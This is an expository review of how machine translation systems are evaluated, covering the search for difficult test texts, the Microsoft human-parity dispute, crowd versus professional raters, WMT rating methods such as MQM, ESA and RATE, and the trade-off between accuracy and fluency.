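An estimator can only choose from texts that have already been collected. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) looks for hard texts on the whole web. A language model first divides broad fields such as law and business into about 3,000 narrow topics. To test a topic, a model with a search engine finds a passage of 20 to 40 words on it, three systems translate the passage into four languages, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the translations. The passage's difficulty is 100 minus the average score.

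Testing every topic thoroughly would be expensive, so the program sometimes tries a topic it has never sampled and otherwise returns to the one that has looked hardest so far, up to a limit of 25 passages. It came within 0.1 points of the hardest topics after about 6% of the work of a full search. The researchers estimate that a $104 search finds harder topics than $10,403 of random sampling.

The hardest topic was the difference between a prison and a jail, with a difficulty of 39.5. Four other legal topics, including leasehold estates, scored between 21.0 and 29.6. On the same scale, news in the 2024 WMT set scored 6.4 and speech 8.3. The 2025 news and speech texts scored 14.3 and 17.3, which supports the organisers' claim that they made the test harder. However, the 2025 segments were also about twice as long, and longer texts tend to score as more difficult. People are poor at guessing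 which topics will be hard. Xu and colleagues mention that Baroque music theory sounds hard but a model may handle it well, while concrete masonry has specialised terms that a model can get wrong.

Another approach is to write new texts. For *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven specialists about how they look for a system's weaknesses. Most started with an input they expected to cause errors and, when they found a small error, kept changing the input to get a bigger one. The paper's program, MT-breaker, imitates this process. A language model reads a text and a system's translation of it, rewrites the text to make it harder, and reads the new translation. After ten rounds, the program keeps the version with the worst automatic score.

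MT-breaker can start from a real text or from nothing. When it started from nothing, the automatic scores fell furthest, but the texts became repetitive and strange. A language model rated the naturalness of the original WMT texts at 93 out of 100, the texts developed from them at 83, and the texts written from nothing at 30. Professional translators and raters then worked on 100 texts from each method. They rated the methods in a similar order of difficulty, but marked some of the texts written from nothing as impossible to translate.

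*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, published in August 2026, changes existing texts word by word. Its program uses a difficulty estimator, Sentinel-src-25, to find the replacement that would lower predicted translation quality most, and a second model to steer the text towards grammatical sentences. In one version, a further stage makes the text more fluent. A news item about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

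On an automatic scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the translations fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Asking a language model to replace two words of each text lowered it only to 0.86. Thirteen human raters also judged five versions of 25 texts on scales from 1 to 5. Their average rating for the translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. Their average ratings for the English texts fell more, from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammar and from 4.4 to 2.8 for plausibility. Many of the new texts were therefore hard to translate partly because they were bad English.

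### What selection can distort

A test set of hard texts is not representative of what people translate. If a company mainly translates short messages to customers, a test full of headlines and property law could favour a system that knows legal terms but is slightly worse at informal messages. Zouhar and colleagues accept this mismatch for their generated texts, which they designed to show how badly a system can fail. A team that wants to know the average quality its users will see needs a random sample of those users' texts, and may need a separate hard set to compare versions of its system.

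The choice of texts can also favour particular systems. If a team picks texts by translating them with four models, as in the table above, the test set will be harder for those four than for their competitors. Sentinel-src avoids this direct bias because it translates nothing, but it was trained on human scores of past systems' translations. Proietti and colleagues found that its predictions matched the human scores unusually closely for an online service called ONLINE-B and unusually loosely for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A test set built with it might therefore be too hard on ONLINE-B and too easy on Gemini 1.5 Pro, though with so few language pairs the difference could be chance.

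MT-breaker's texts are designed to exploit the weaknesses of one system, so Zouhar and colleagues warn against using them to compare that system with others. They suggest attacking each system separately and comparing how badly each one fails.

A search guided by an automatic score can also go wrong by finding texts that the metric scores inaccurately. This happened when Xu and colleagues guided the search only with a metric called MetricX. The difficulty according to MetricX rose from 17.3 after 2,000 steps to 20.1 after 20,000, while the difficulty according to Gemini's scores fell slightly, from 6.5 to 5.7. Guiding the search with both scores gave a compromise between the two.

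Hard texts may also be harder to judge, which would add noise to the comparison between systems. A garbled source has no clearly right translation, so raters have little basis for agreeing. The 2025 campaign does not show whether raters also agree less on ordinary difficult texts, because Kocmi and colleagues report agreement for each language pair without an easier set for comparison.

Sentinel-src-24's difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with text length, so the hard texts it picks are usually longer and take more time to rate. A hundred hard segments will therefore usually need a larger annotation budget than a hundred random ones.

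### Lower scores and clearer differences

A harder test set can lower average scores without making systems easier to tell apart, because the difference between their scores may vary more as it grows. If the better system's lead rises from 2 points to 3 but the standard deviation of the difference also rises from 10 to 15, the team still needs 196 segments to detect the lead.

Zouhar and colleagues used MT-breaker to create one set of texts by attacking Google Translate and three Google language models (Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) at the same time, so that all four faced the same texts. Starting from real WMT texts, the process lowered the three language models' automatic scores by 11 or 12 points, but the gap between the best and worst of the three only grew from 0.7 to 0.8 points. Google Translate, the weakest system, went from 4.3 points behind the best to 7.9. In this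 test, the harder texts widened the weak system's deficit but barely separated the strong ones. Texts written from scratch widened the gap among the three to 3.7 points, but those texts were unnatural.

The texts that Sentinel-src picks have a similar limitation. Proietti and colleagues measured how much the systems' translations of each text differed. Texts that were hard according to the human scores drew more varied translations, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.49 on two measures. The difficulty that Sentinel-src-24 predicted had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.09 with the same measures, although its hard texts did draw fewer identical translations (a correlation of 0.36). This suggests that the difficulty estimate cannot replace WMT's second selection step, which picks texts by how much their translations differ.

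The most direct evidence for using hard texts comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared hard subsets of their texts with random subsets. On the hard ones, the average gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking was larger, the differences were more often statistically significant, and the ranking was closer to the one from the full set. They took the idea from earlier work by Vilém Zouhar, Peng Cui and Mrinmaya Sachan on choosing texts for human evaluation, which found that using difficult texts, or texts on which systems' scores vary widely, tends to make ranking systems more efficient. But Xu and colleagues scored their translations automatically, so their result doesn't account for the extra time raters need for hard texts or any extra disagreement between them.

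The 2025 campaign does not clearly show whether harder texts help human raters separate systems. Its ranking tables contain 98 clusters among 268 entries in the 14 language pairs with ESA scores, or about 0.37 clusters per entry. The 2024 campaign, which used easier texts, produced 0.52. This drop does not show that harder texts made separation worse, because other conditions also changed. Each system had about 400 ratings in 2025, compared with about 750 the year before. The organisers also changed how they calculate rank ranges, and more systems competed in each language pair, which makes it easier for overlaps to join them into one large cluster.

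A direct test would have the same raters spend equal time on hard texts and on random texts, then count how many pairs of systems each set separates. A simpler version would need no new ratings. Proietti and colleagues used the 2024 ratings to show that the hardest quarter of texts gets lower scores, and the same ratings could show whether that quarter also separates more pairs of systems than a random quarter of equal length.

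## Crowd workers or professional translators

Hard texts help distinguish systems only if raters notice the mistakes. For years, researchers relied heavily on crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online and usually have no training in translation. In 2018, a claim that a machine had matched human translators started a dispute over whether such raters could see the difference between machine and human translation.

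### Microsoft's claim of human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators did. The paper counts a system as reaching human parity when raters' scores for its translations of a test set do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations.

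The test set was 2,001 sentences from the 2017 WMT campaign. WMT's human reference contained errors, so the researchers ordered a new one and told the translators to work from scratch. They also ordered a version in which people corrected the output of Google Translate. They compared these three human versions with three Microsoft systems, two online services and the campaign's best system.

The raters were bilingual crowd workers who used Direct Assessment. Each saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, without the surrounding text, and scored how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers excluded raters who failed the method's quality checks. They ran six evaluations with 15 raters each, three on one sample of sentences and one on each of three other samples.

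The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 in the pooled results for the repeated sample, and the new human translation averaged 68.5. The difference was not significant. The three Microsoft systems shared the top cluster with that translation in all six rounds.

Under this definition of parity, an evaluation with low statistical power is more likely to find parity where none exists. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Yvette Graham, Barry Haddow and Philipp Koehn found that the 1,629 pooled ratings per system covered only 181 distinct sentences, with nine ratings each. They calculated that an evaluation needs about 385 distinct sentences to have 80% power to detect a gap like the one between the human translation and one of the Microsoft systems.

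### Two re-evaluations

Hassan's group published its translations and ratings, and two other groups had new raters judge some of the same translations. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared ratings by professional translators with ratings by other bilingual raters. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared ratings of single sentences with ratings of whole documents.

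| | Hassan and colleagues | Toral and colleagues | Läubli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 15 bilingual crowd workers per round | 2 professional translators and 3 bilingual researchers in language technology | 8 professional translators |
| What they judged | Single sentences in random order | Sentences in their original order, with the source sentences before and after | Single sentences in random order, and whole documents |
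| Source texts | Half Chinese originals, half translations from English | Both kinds, analysed separately | Chinese originals only |
| Judgement | A score from 0 to 100 for one translation | A ranking of three translations | The better of two translations, or a tie |

Toral and colleagues collected 6,675 pairwise comparisons on 49 news articles and converted them into one score per translation with the TrueSkill method. On Chinese originals, the human translation scored 1.94 and the Microsoft system 1.20, a significant difference. The gap was larger in the professional translators' judgments (2.25 against 1.20) than in the researchers' (1.32 against 0.94), and it was significant only for the professionals. The researchers had made more comparisons than the professionals, so a shortage of data does not explain their non-significant result.

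The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13. Kappa measures agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Both values are low, and with five raters, individual differences may explain part of the gap between the groups.

In the other study, four of the professionals judged which translation better expressed the meaning of the source. On single sentences, they preferred the machine translation in 49.5% of cases and the human one in 41.4%, not a significant difference. On whole documents, they preferred the human translation in 52% of cases and the machine one in 37%, a significant difference. The other four saw only the English and judged which text read better. They preferred the human translation for both single sentences and documents.

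Läubli and colleagues give an example of an error that a rater can see only in context. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator consistently calls the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the system calls it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who reads one of these sentences alone cannot know that the name changes elsewhere.

Professional raters were not enough, because without the surrounding text they could not distinguish the accuracy of the two translations any better than Microsoft's crowd workers could.

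### Translated source texts

WMT used to test both translation directions with one set of texts. Half of the Chinese sentences came from Chinese news, and people translated the other half from English news. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original text, which makes it easier to translate. Toral and colleagues found that the ratio of different words to total words was 13% higher in the Chinese originals than in the translated half.

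This mixture hid a difference in Microsoft's results. On the 92 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation averaged 67.1 and the best Microsoft system 64.8. On the 89 sentences originally written in English, the human translation averaged 70.0 and the best Microsoft system 73.8. These opposite leads nearly cancelled out in the pooled results, producing a near-tie.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn found the same bias when they split the Direct Assessment scores from the 2017 and 2018 WMT campaigns by the original language of the text. In each of 16 language pairs, more than 90% of the systems scored higher on translated source texts. The average advantage ranged from 1.7 points (Russian to English) to 18.0 points (English to Latvian).

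Translated texts distort comparisons between machines less than comparisons between machines and people, because they raise the scores of most machines together. In five cases, the two halves of the test set ranked the systems identically. The rankings agreed least for Turkish to English in 2018, with a Kendall's tau of 0.40.

Graham and her colleagues then repeated the Microsoft evaluation with crowd workers. They used only Chinese originals, showed the sentences in order within their documents, and collected ratings of about 900 distinct sentences per system. The human translation averaged 80.3 and the best Microsoft system 76.5, a significant difference. Crowd workers could therefore detect the gap given suitable texts, enough context and a large enough sample. However, about half of the ratings came from workers who failed the quality checks.

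The same workers also scored each document as a whole. The human translation led again, by 78.9 to 76.0, but with only about 110 documents per system the difference was not statistically significant. Whole documents expose more errors, but raters must read much more text for each score. The 2018 document comparison used only 50 documents and may have exaggerated the human lead, since significant results from small samples tend to overstate differences.

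### Recommendations from the two groups

The two groups later published joint advice. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, advise researchers to:

- choose professional translators as raters;
- evaluate documents, not sentences;
- have raters judge fluency as well as accuracy;
- avoid heavy editing of reference translations for fluency;
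- use texts originally written in the source language.

The advice on editing comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers ordered a second human translation from a company that revised its work heavily for good English. When professionals compared whole documents, they judged the first translation more accurate 64% of the time and the second 27%. Unlike the first, the second was not significantly more accurate than the Microsoft system. In a sample of 150 sentences, the second translation lost some content in 62, the first in 22 and the machine translation in 34.

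WMT adopted two of the recommendations in 2019, using only original source texts and giving raters access to the whole document. That year, raters judged the human translation from English to Czech significantly better than the output of a system that had beaten the human reference in 2018. The comparison supports the recommendations but doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Four sets of ratings for the same translations

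The re-evaluations of the Microsoft system compared only a few translations. Freitag and colleagues had different groups rate the output of many systems from the 2020 WMT campaign. They used 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments, with ten sets of translations for each language pair. The sets included three human references for German and two for English.

They compared four evaluations of this material:

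- **WMT's original scores from 0 to 100.** Researchers and translators had rated the German. Crowd workers had rated the English by comparing it with a human reference, without seeing the Chinese.
- **Crowd workers with a scale from 0 to 6.** They rated each segment once and could see the whole document.
- **Professional translators with the same scale.** A group of six per language pair gave three ratings to each segment.
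- **Professional translators with MQM.** Another six per language pair marked errors, also with three ratings per segment.

The researchers assigned each document to three of the six professional raters, using all 20 possible groups of three in turn. Each rated all ten translations of the document without knowing where they came from. This made the comparison fairer than in WMT's evaluation, where different systems were rated on different documents.

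The last two columns of the table count how many pairs of systems each evaluation put in the same order as the MQM ratings, based on the published rankings.

| Evaluation | Places of the human references in German | Places of the human references in English | Pairs in MQM order, German | Pairs in MQM order, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0 to 100 | 1, 4, 10 | 9 (last; only one ranked) | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
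| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, and one tie |
| Professionals, MQM | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | | |

WMT's ranking for Chinese to English agreed with the MQM ranking on exactly half of the pairs, the rate expected by chance. Among the machine systems, DiDi_NLP came second in WMT's ranking and second to last under MQM.

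The crowd workers matched 91% of the pairs on German but only 60% on English. A team that used crowd workers for English to German would have reached mostly the same conclusions as one that paid for MQM. However, the crowd workers hardly distinguished between translations. Their averages for German ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16 on the same scale.

The professionals produced almost the same ranking with a simple scale as with MQM. In this study, the choice of raters therefore mattered more than the choice between these two methods. The professionals' advantage may come partly from having three ratings per segment instead of one, an effect the study did not separate from their skill.

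Freitag and colleagues considered the simple scale sufficient for a campaign like WMT if professional translators do the rating. They recommended MQM for comparing close systems, because two Chinese-to-English systems that differed by 0.04 points on the simple scale were further apart under MQM. The scales have different ranges, though, so a larger gap in points does not by itself prove that MQM detects the difference more reliably.

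The groups disagreed most about a German reference that linguists had paraphrased, using different words and sentence structures. WMT's raters ranked it last, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues concluded that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

MQM showed the widest gap between humans and machines. Into German, the references had 0.75 to 1.41 penalty points per segment and the best machine had 2.02. Into English, the two references had 3.43 and 3.62 and the best machine had 5.03. Mistranslations accounted for most of the gap, but from Chinese to English, human translators lost more points than the machines for leaving content out.

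### Who rates now

The 2018 and 2021 studies' finding that machines trailed human translators does not apply to current systems, but their advice about raters has lasted longer. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), MQM and ESA are now the de facto gold standards at WMT.

Professionals still do MQM annotation. Riley and colleagues used eight professional translators for Chinese to English and ten for English to German, all of whom regularly did MQM ratings. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also used professionals, who rated long web texts under guidelines adapted from Freitag and colleagues, with two raters for each translation.

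WMT's raters are a more mixed group and still include paid bilingual speakers, who see each segment within its document. The organisers plan to keep document context in 2026.

### The human reference as a check on raters

There is no known correct ranking of translation systems, so researchers cannot count how often raters are right. Freitag and colleagues, among others, therefore used the human reference translation to test raters. If professional translations are better than machine translations, a sound evaluation should rank the reference at least as high as the machine translations, and raters who rank it lower have probably overlooked something.

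In 2018, Läubli and colleagues stated that they assumed human translation was still superior, and there was good evidence for this at the time. For the joint paper, they had a bilingual researcher look for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. The researcher found errors in 81 of the sentences from the first human translation and in 118 of those from the Microsoft system. The system also translated each sentence separately, so it could keep a name consistent through an article only by luck.

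Even then, the test depended on the quality of the reference. In Microsoft's evaluation, WMT's old reference averaged 62.1, more than six points below the new one. The new reference was uneven too. One sentence in it reads "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", where the English original was about a cozy makeover of a loft. Both of Toral's professionals ranked the machine's version above this one. Toral and colleagues suspected that the new reference was the work of inexperienced translators or poorly corrected machine output.

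Passing the test also did not prove that raters could tell one machine from another. In Freitag's data, both groups of professionals ranked the references first by a wide margin, but the best machines differed far less from one another.

The test stopped working when machine translations became good enough to outrank the reference, as they did in most language pairs of the 2025 campaign. If the reference ranks low now, the raters may have missed the machines' errors or preferred their literal style, or the machines may have been better, and the ranking alone cannot show which.

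The 2026 campaign provides an example. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked the campaign's translations without human ratings. It gave human translations made from scratch an average rank of 13.3, and machine translations corrected by people one of 1.3. The paper suggests that the judge may reward polished work or favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source. It leaves the question to the official human evaluation, but human raters can share the same preference, as the German paraphrases showed.

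Reference translations are also changing. WMT's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026) says that the organisers will encourage translators to correct machine output and that many language pairs will have no human reference. A corrected translation allows a narrower test of raters, who should prefer it to the uncorrected output. Microsoft's crowd workers passed a test of this kind in 2018, giving the corrected Google translations 67.3 and Google Translate's own output 54.1, but they missed the smaller gap between the new human translation and the Microsoft system. Such a test is more useful if the corrections are small, and someone has to check that they are improvements.

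Researchers can also repeat an evaluation with new raters, which reveals rater noise but not a bias that both groups share, such as a preference for literal translations.

Comparing a cheap evaluation with a more careful one can reveal such a bias, provided the careful raters do not share it. Kocmi and colleagues did this when they tested ESA against an earlier MQM evaluation, as did Freitag and colleagues when they used MQM to judge the crowd workers. The method assumes that the careful ratings are closer to the truth. Freitag and colleagues could support that assumption because human references came top in their ranking, but researchers evaluating today's best systems usually lack that evidence.

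## More time and a finer scale for expert raters

In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Popov and colleagues compared quick and careful ratings of the same English-to-Russian translations. The translations came from the 2024 WMT campaign, and WMT's raters had already scored them with ESA. Two new groups rated them again. One group also used ESA, while the other, made up of experts, worked without time pressure and used a new method called RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation).

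The sample had 497 segments of news, fiction, social media posts and speech. Each segment had a human reference and translations from seven machine systems that had done well in the campaign, for a total of 3,976 translations.

The experts were 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation. Each had passed an interview and a test that involved correcting a translation and checking its facts. The ESA group consisted of in-house raters who were native speakers of Russian with advanced English. They did not need a degree or experience as translators. Raters in both groups saw all eight translations of a segment together, along with the surrounding text.

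### How RATE works

An expert rates each translation in four steps:

- Mark each error in the translation or, if something is missing, in the source.
- Choose a category. Four categories concern meaning (mistranslation, undertranslation, overtranslation and omission). Six concern form (grammar, fluency, style, inconsistency, names, and text such as computer code that should have stayed in the original). Rare cases go under "other".
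- Give the error a severity from 1 to 5 and write a comment on it.
- Score the whole translation twice from 0 to 100. The accuracy score is for how faithfully it conveys the meaning, and the fluency score is for how natural and correct the Russian is.

The list of categories is much shorter than MQM's, whose core version has 36 subcategories. Popov and colleagues argue that some of these overlap and force raters into arbitrary choices. In their list, undertranslation means that a translation is too general. If a repair manual says to drain the fluid from a car's differential, meaning gear oil, translating "fluid" with a Russian word for any liquid is an undertranslation. Translating "meal" as "lunch" is an overtranslation because "lunch" is too specific.

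A severity 1 error is one that other translators might not consider an error. Levels 2 and 3 cover problems such as awkward wording, and levels 4 and 5 cover errors that seriously distort the meaning or mislead the reader.

The researchers calculate three overall scores from these ratings. The RATE score is the sum of the severities. The MQM-style score counts levels 4 and 5 as major errors and levels 2 and 3 as minor ones, and ignores level 1. The third score, used for comparison with ESA, is the average of accuracy and fluency. A translation with errors of severity 5, 3 and 1 has a RATE score of 9 and an MQM-style score of 6. If the worst error had a severity of 4 instead, the RATE score would fall to 8, but the MQM-style score would not change.

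### Rating time and missed errors

| | WMT raters, ESA | In-house raters, ESA | Experts, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 0.57 minutes (34 seconds) | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per translation | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Clusters, scores from 0 to 100 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters, MQM-style scores | 4 | 5 | 8 |

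The 6.31 minutes are for one translation, not for a screen of eight, since the study's table gives the time "per segment per system". Rating eight translations in that time would leave an expert an implausible 47 seconds to read each one, mark nearly five errors, and give every error a category, a severity and a comment. In *Beyond Prompts*, a 2026 follow-up from the same company, experts using RATE on longer segments took a median of 14 minutes per translation.

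The 34-second figure is less certain. It may not describe these Russian ratings, because it equals the median from the English-to-German test in which Kocmi and colleagues introduced ESA, and the RATE study cites that test. In 2025, WMT's English-to-Russian raters took about 68 seconds on longer segments, still far less than the experts took.

The in-house raters marked almost as many major errors as the experts did. Most of the extra errors the experts marked were minor, although the two groups used different severity scales, so the counts are not strictly comparable. The in-house raters marked errors faster, at about 1.4 per minute of median rating time, compared with 1.1 for WMT's raters and 0.7 for the experts.

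Popov and colleagues checked how often the two groups' error marks overlapped. The experts' marks covered 90% of those made by WMT's raters, but the WMT raters' marks covered only 21% of the experts'. The 90% is too high because the researchers counted a translation as a perfect match if WMT's raters had marked nothing on it. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that WMT's raters missed many real errors. As explained earlier, missed errors increase the number of segments an evaluation needs.

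Experts miss errors too. In *Beyond Prompts*, three experts independently rated each of 600 translations. An expert marked only 47% of the errors that a colleague had marked, and 65% of the major ones. Part of this gap is disagreement about what counts as an error, but the ratings don't show whether a rater who left an error unmarked disagreed or overlooked it.

### Better raters or a better method

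The in-house group used WMT's method but separated the eight systems into six clusters, while WMT's scores on the same texts gave two. RATE added only one cluster on the scale from 0 to 100 but three on the MQM-style scale. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter more than the method.

Kocmi and colleagues had seen something similar with MQM. When two groups of raters used the method on the same English-to-German translations, one marked 3.37 errors per segment and the other 0.53. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to differences between the raters.

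*Beyond Prompts* gives a more direct test, because experts and in-house raters both used RATE. When judging which of two translations was better, experts agreed with other experts in 75% of cases, and in-house raters agreed with experts in 68%. With only 300 pairs of translations, chance could account for much of that gap. The comparison also favours the experts, who are likely to share habits with the colleagues they were compared with.

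But it is unclear what made the in-house group better than WMT's raters. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which uses ratings from the same WMT campaign, describes WMT's raters as professional translators. If so, the in-house group did better without translation training, and qualifications cannot be the reason. The in-house group took four times as long, had extra instructions with examples of Russian errors, and saw eight translations at once, while WMT's raters judged one system's translation at a time. Any of these differences could have produced the extra clusters, and the study did not test them separately.

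### How one score can hide a gain

Even perfect raters with unlimited texts can miss an improvement if they report one combined score. Suppose a team's new version raises accuracy from 80 to 83 but lowers fluency from 85 to 82. Both versions average 82.5, and rating more segments would only confirm the tie. Yet a company that translates contracts would probably want the new version for its accuracy.

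This happened at the top of the experts' ranking:

| | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 76.1 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| Yandex Translate | 73.9 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

Dubformer, the best machine system, beat the human reference by 2.8 points on accuracy but lost by 3.0 on fluency, so the two were nearly tied on average. Dubformer comes first if accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the total, and otherwise the human reference does. Unbabel and Yandex were also nearly tied on average, with Unbabel more accurate and Yandex more fluent.

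The experts did distinguish accuracy from fluency. Their accuracy scores fell mainly with the number of meaning errors (a Kendall's tau of −0.65, compared with −0.21 for errors of form). Their fluency scores fell mainly with the number of errors of form (−0.61, compared with −0.27 for meaning errors).

However, a team that tests fluency and accuracy scores separately, each at the 5% level, has up to a 10% chance of finding at least one difference that does not exist. It must also decide how much fluency it would give up for accuracy, a tradeoff that is implicit in a combined score.

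### Why accuracy and fluency pull apart

In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that good systems have to trade accuracy against naturalness. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but doesn't show that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

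They define accuracy as how closely translations match the meaning of the source or of a reference translation. They define naturalness as a property of a system's output as a whole. A system is perfectly natural if no observer could reliably tell a collection of its translations from texts originally written in the target language.

Requiring more naturalness rules out some systems and adds none, so the best accuracy that any system could reach either falls or stays the same. Under a further mathematical condition, each additional gain in naturalness lowers this limit by at least as much as the one before. A system well below the limit can still improve in both accuracy and naturalness, while a system at the limit generally has to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

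The proof depends on a standard of naturalness that is independent of the source language, and it does not show how close today's systems are to the limit. To examine this, Flamich and colleagues calculated separate accuracy and fluency scores from the MQM ratings in the 2024 WMT campaign. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent. Among the best systems, the more accurate ones were less fluent, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's system, which led the automatic rankings, was strong on accuracy and weaker on fluency.

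A reversal among the best systems could also arise without any limit. If two systems have the same total, the one with higher accuracy must have lower fluency, so systems picked for similar totals will tend to show a trade-off. In either case, developers may find that two strong systems with nearly equal combined scores still differ noticeably in accuracy and fluency.

### What readers of novels preferred

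The systems in the RATE study date from 2024, but newer ones seem to have a similar weakness in fiction. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare published English translations of the opening chapters of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine translations of the same chapters. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced the machine versions in several rounds of drafting and review.

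Two readers read about 8,000 words of each book in both versions, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which is not a statistically significant majority. A day or more later, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words and chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons. This majority remained significant after the researchers allowed for repeated judgements by the same readers on the same books.

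Readers' most common reason for preferring the human version was that it read smoothly. They could not reliably identify the machine translation, guessing correctly in 17 of 30 cases. Preferences varied widely between books. Readers chose the machine version in 88% of passages from one novel but only 4% from another.

These readers did not check the translations against the originals, so their choices reflect how well the English read, not how accurate it was. This agrees with the Russian experts' ratings, which put the human reference ahead only on fluency. Automatic metrics scored the machine translations higher, so a developer relying on them would have reached the opposite conclusion from the readers.

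For English to Russian, *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (2025) tested the systems from the following year's campaign on specific linguistic problems. The best systems often translated these naturally, but literal word order and rigid translations of set phrases were still common.

### Whether the extra clusters are right

More clusters show that the raters' scores consistently separated the systems, but not that the ranking is correct. Experts who share a dislike of informal Russian would also produce significant gaps between systems. Since only one expert rated each segment, the tests do not show whether 13 other experts would have ranked the systems in the same order.

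Some of the clusters also look too fine for the data. Seven clusters among eight systems allow only one tie, yet the human reference and Dubformer differ by just 0.07 points, and Unbabel and Yandex by 0.22. The researchers must therefore have counted at least one of these differences as significant. With 497 segments, even the larger difference would be significant only if the per-segment differences had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points or less. The earlier calculations used a standard deviation of 15, which was already a favourable assumption.

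This is probably because Popov and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test, which can find a significant difference between two systems with the same average if one is slightly better on most segments and much worse on a few. The averages alone would give a developer no reason to prefer either system.

The two careful groups also disagree about the winner. On the scale from 0 to 100, the experts put the human reference narrowly first, while the in-house group put Dubformer first and the reference third, three points behind. Noise in single ratings does not explain this, because the in-house group later rated everything twice more, and the reference was still third and three points behind on the average of all three ratings.

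A better explanation is that the groups weighed fluency differently. Fluency makes up half of the experts' combined score, while the labels on ESA's scale mainly describe how much of the meaning is preserved. The in-house group's top three (Dubformer, Claude 3.5, human reference) are also the experts' top three for accuracy, in the same order. Lower down, the in-house raters placed Yandex above GPT-4, although the experts found GPT-4 more accurate.

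The average quick ratings from WMT and from the in-house group each put 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts' averages. In Kocmi and colleagues' experiment, the two groups of MQM raters also put nearly all pairs of systems in the same order. In both cases, the careful ratings mostly made the order more certain. The changes they did make involved the human reference or systems with similar scores, and these comparisons matter most to a team choosing between two strong versions.

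No raters used both ESA and RATE, which the researchers attribute to the cost of hiring experts. The study also covered only one language pair, in which machine translation is already strong. Five of the six authors work for Yandex, whose system was in the ranking, but there is little sign that this helped the system's rank. On the scale from 0 to 100, Yandex Translate came fifth with both WMT's raters and the experts, and fourth with the in-house group. It came third on that group's MQM-style score.

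### What the extra time costs

The median times give a rough idea of the work needed to rate all 3,976 translations once. The table uses the wages implied by the cost estimates in *Beyond Prompts*, about $14 an hour for experts and $4 for in-house raters. The first row assumes that WMT's raters earn the in-house wage.

| | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the speed of WMT's raters | 38 | $150 |
| At the speed of the in-house group | 163 | $650 |
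| At the speed of the experts | 418 | $5,800 |

The true totals are probably higher, because some translations take much longer than the median. Experts in *Beyond Prompts* took a median of 14 minutes per translation, but their total working time averaged about 21 minutes. Wages in many countries are also several times higher.

In the time an expert needs for one translation, a rater working at WMT's speed can score 11. A team could therefore score 11 times as many segments in the same hours and detect gaps about 3.3 times smaller. To justify the extra time, careful ratings have to make the gaps between systems at least 3.3 times larger relative to the noise. The first and seventh systems differ by 9.6 points in the experts' averages and by 4.9 in those of WMT's raters, so wider gaps account for a factor of about two, and the rest would have to come from lower noise.

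That calculation assumes that quick raters miss errors at random. If they consistently overlook subtle errors, which account for most of the differences between the best systems, rating more segments will not make up for it. The 2024 campaign gives this view some support. Popov and colleagues found that the complete set of WMT ratings for English to Russian produced only one more cluster than their sample did, and that the extra cluster only separated the human reference from the rest.

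The in-house group looks like the better value for most purposes. It reached six clusters in about 40% of the experts' hours and at roughly a ninth of the cost. Collecting three in-house ratings per translation would take slightly longer than collecting one expert rating. The extra ratings made the scores more stable and moved the ranking a little closer to the experts', but the number of clusters stayed at six.

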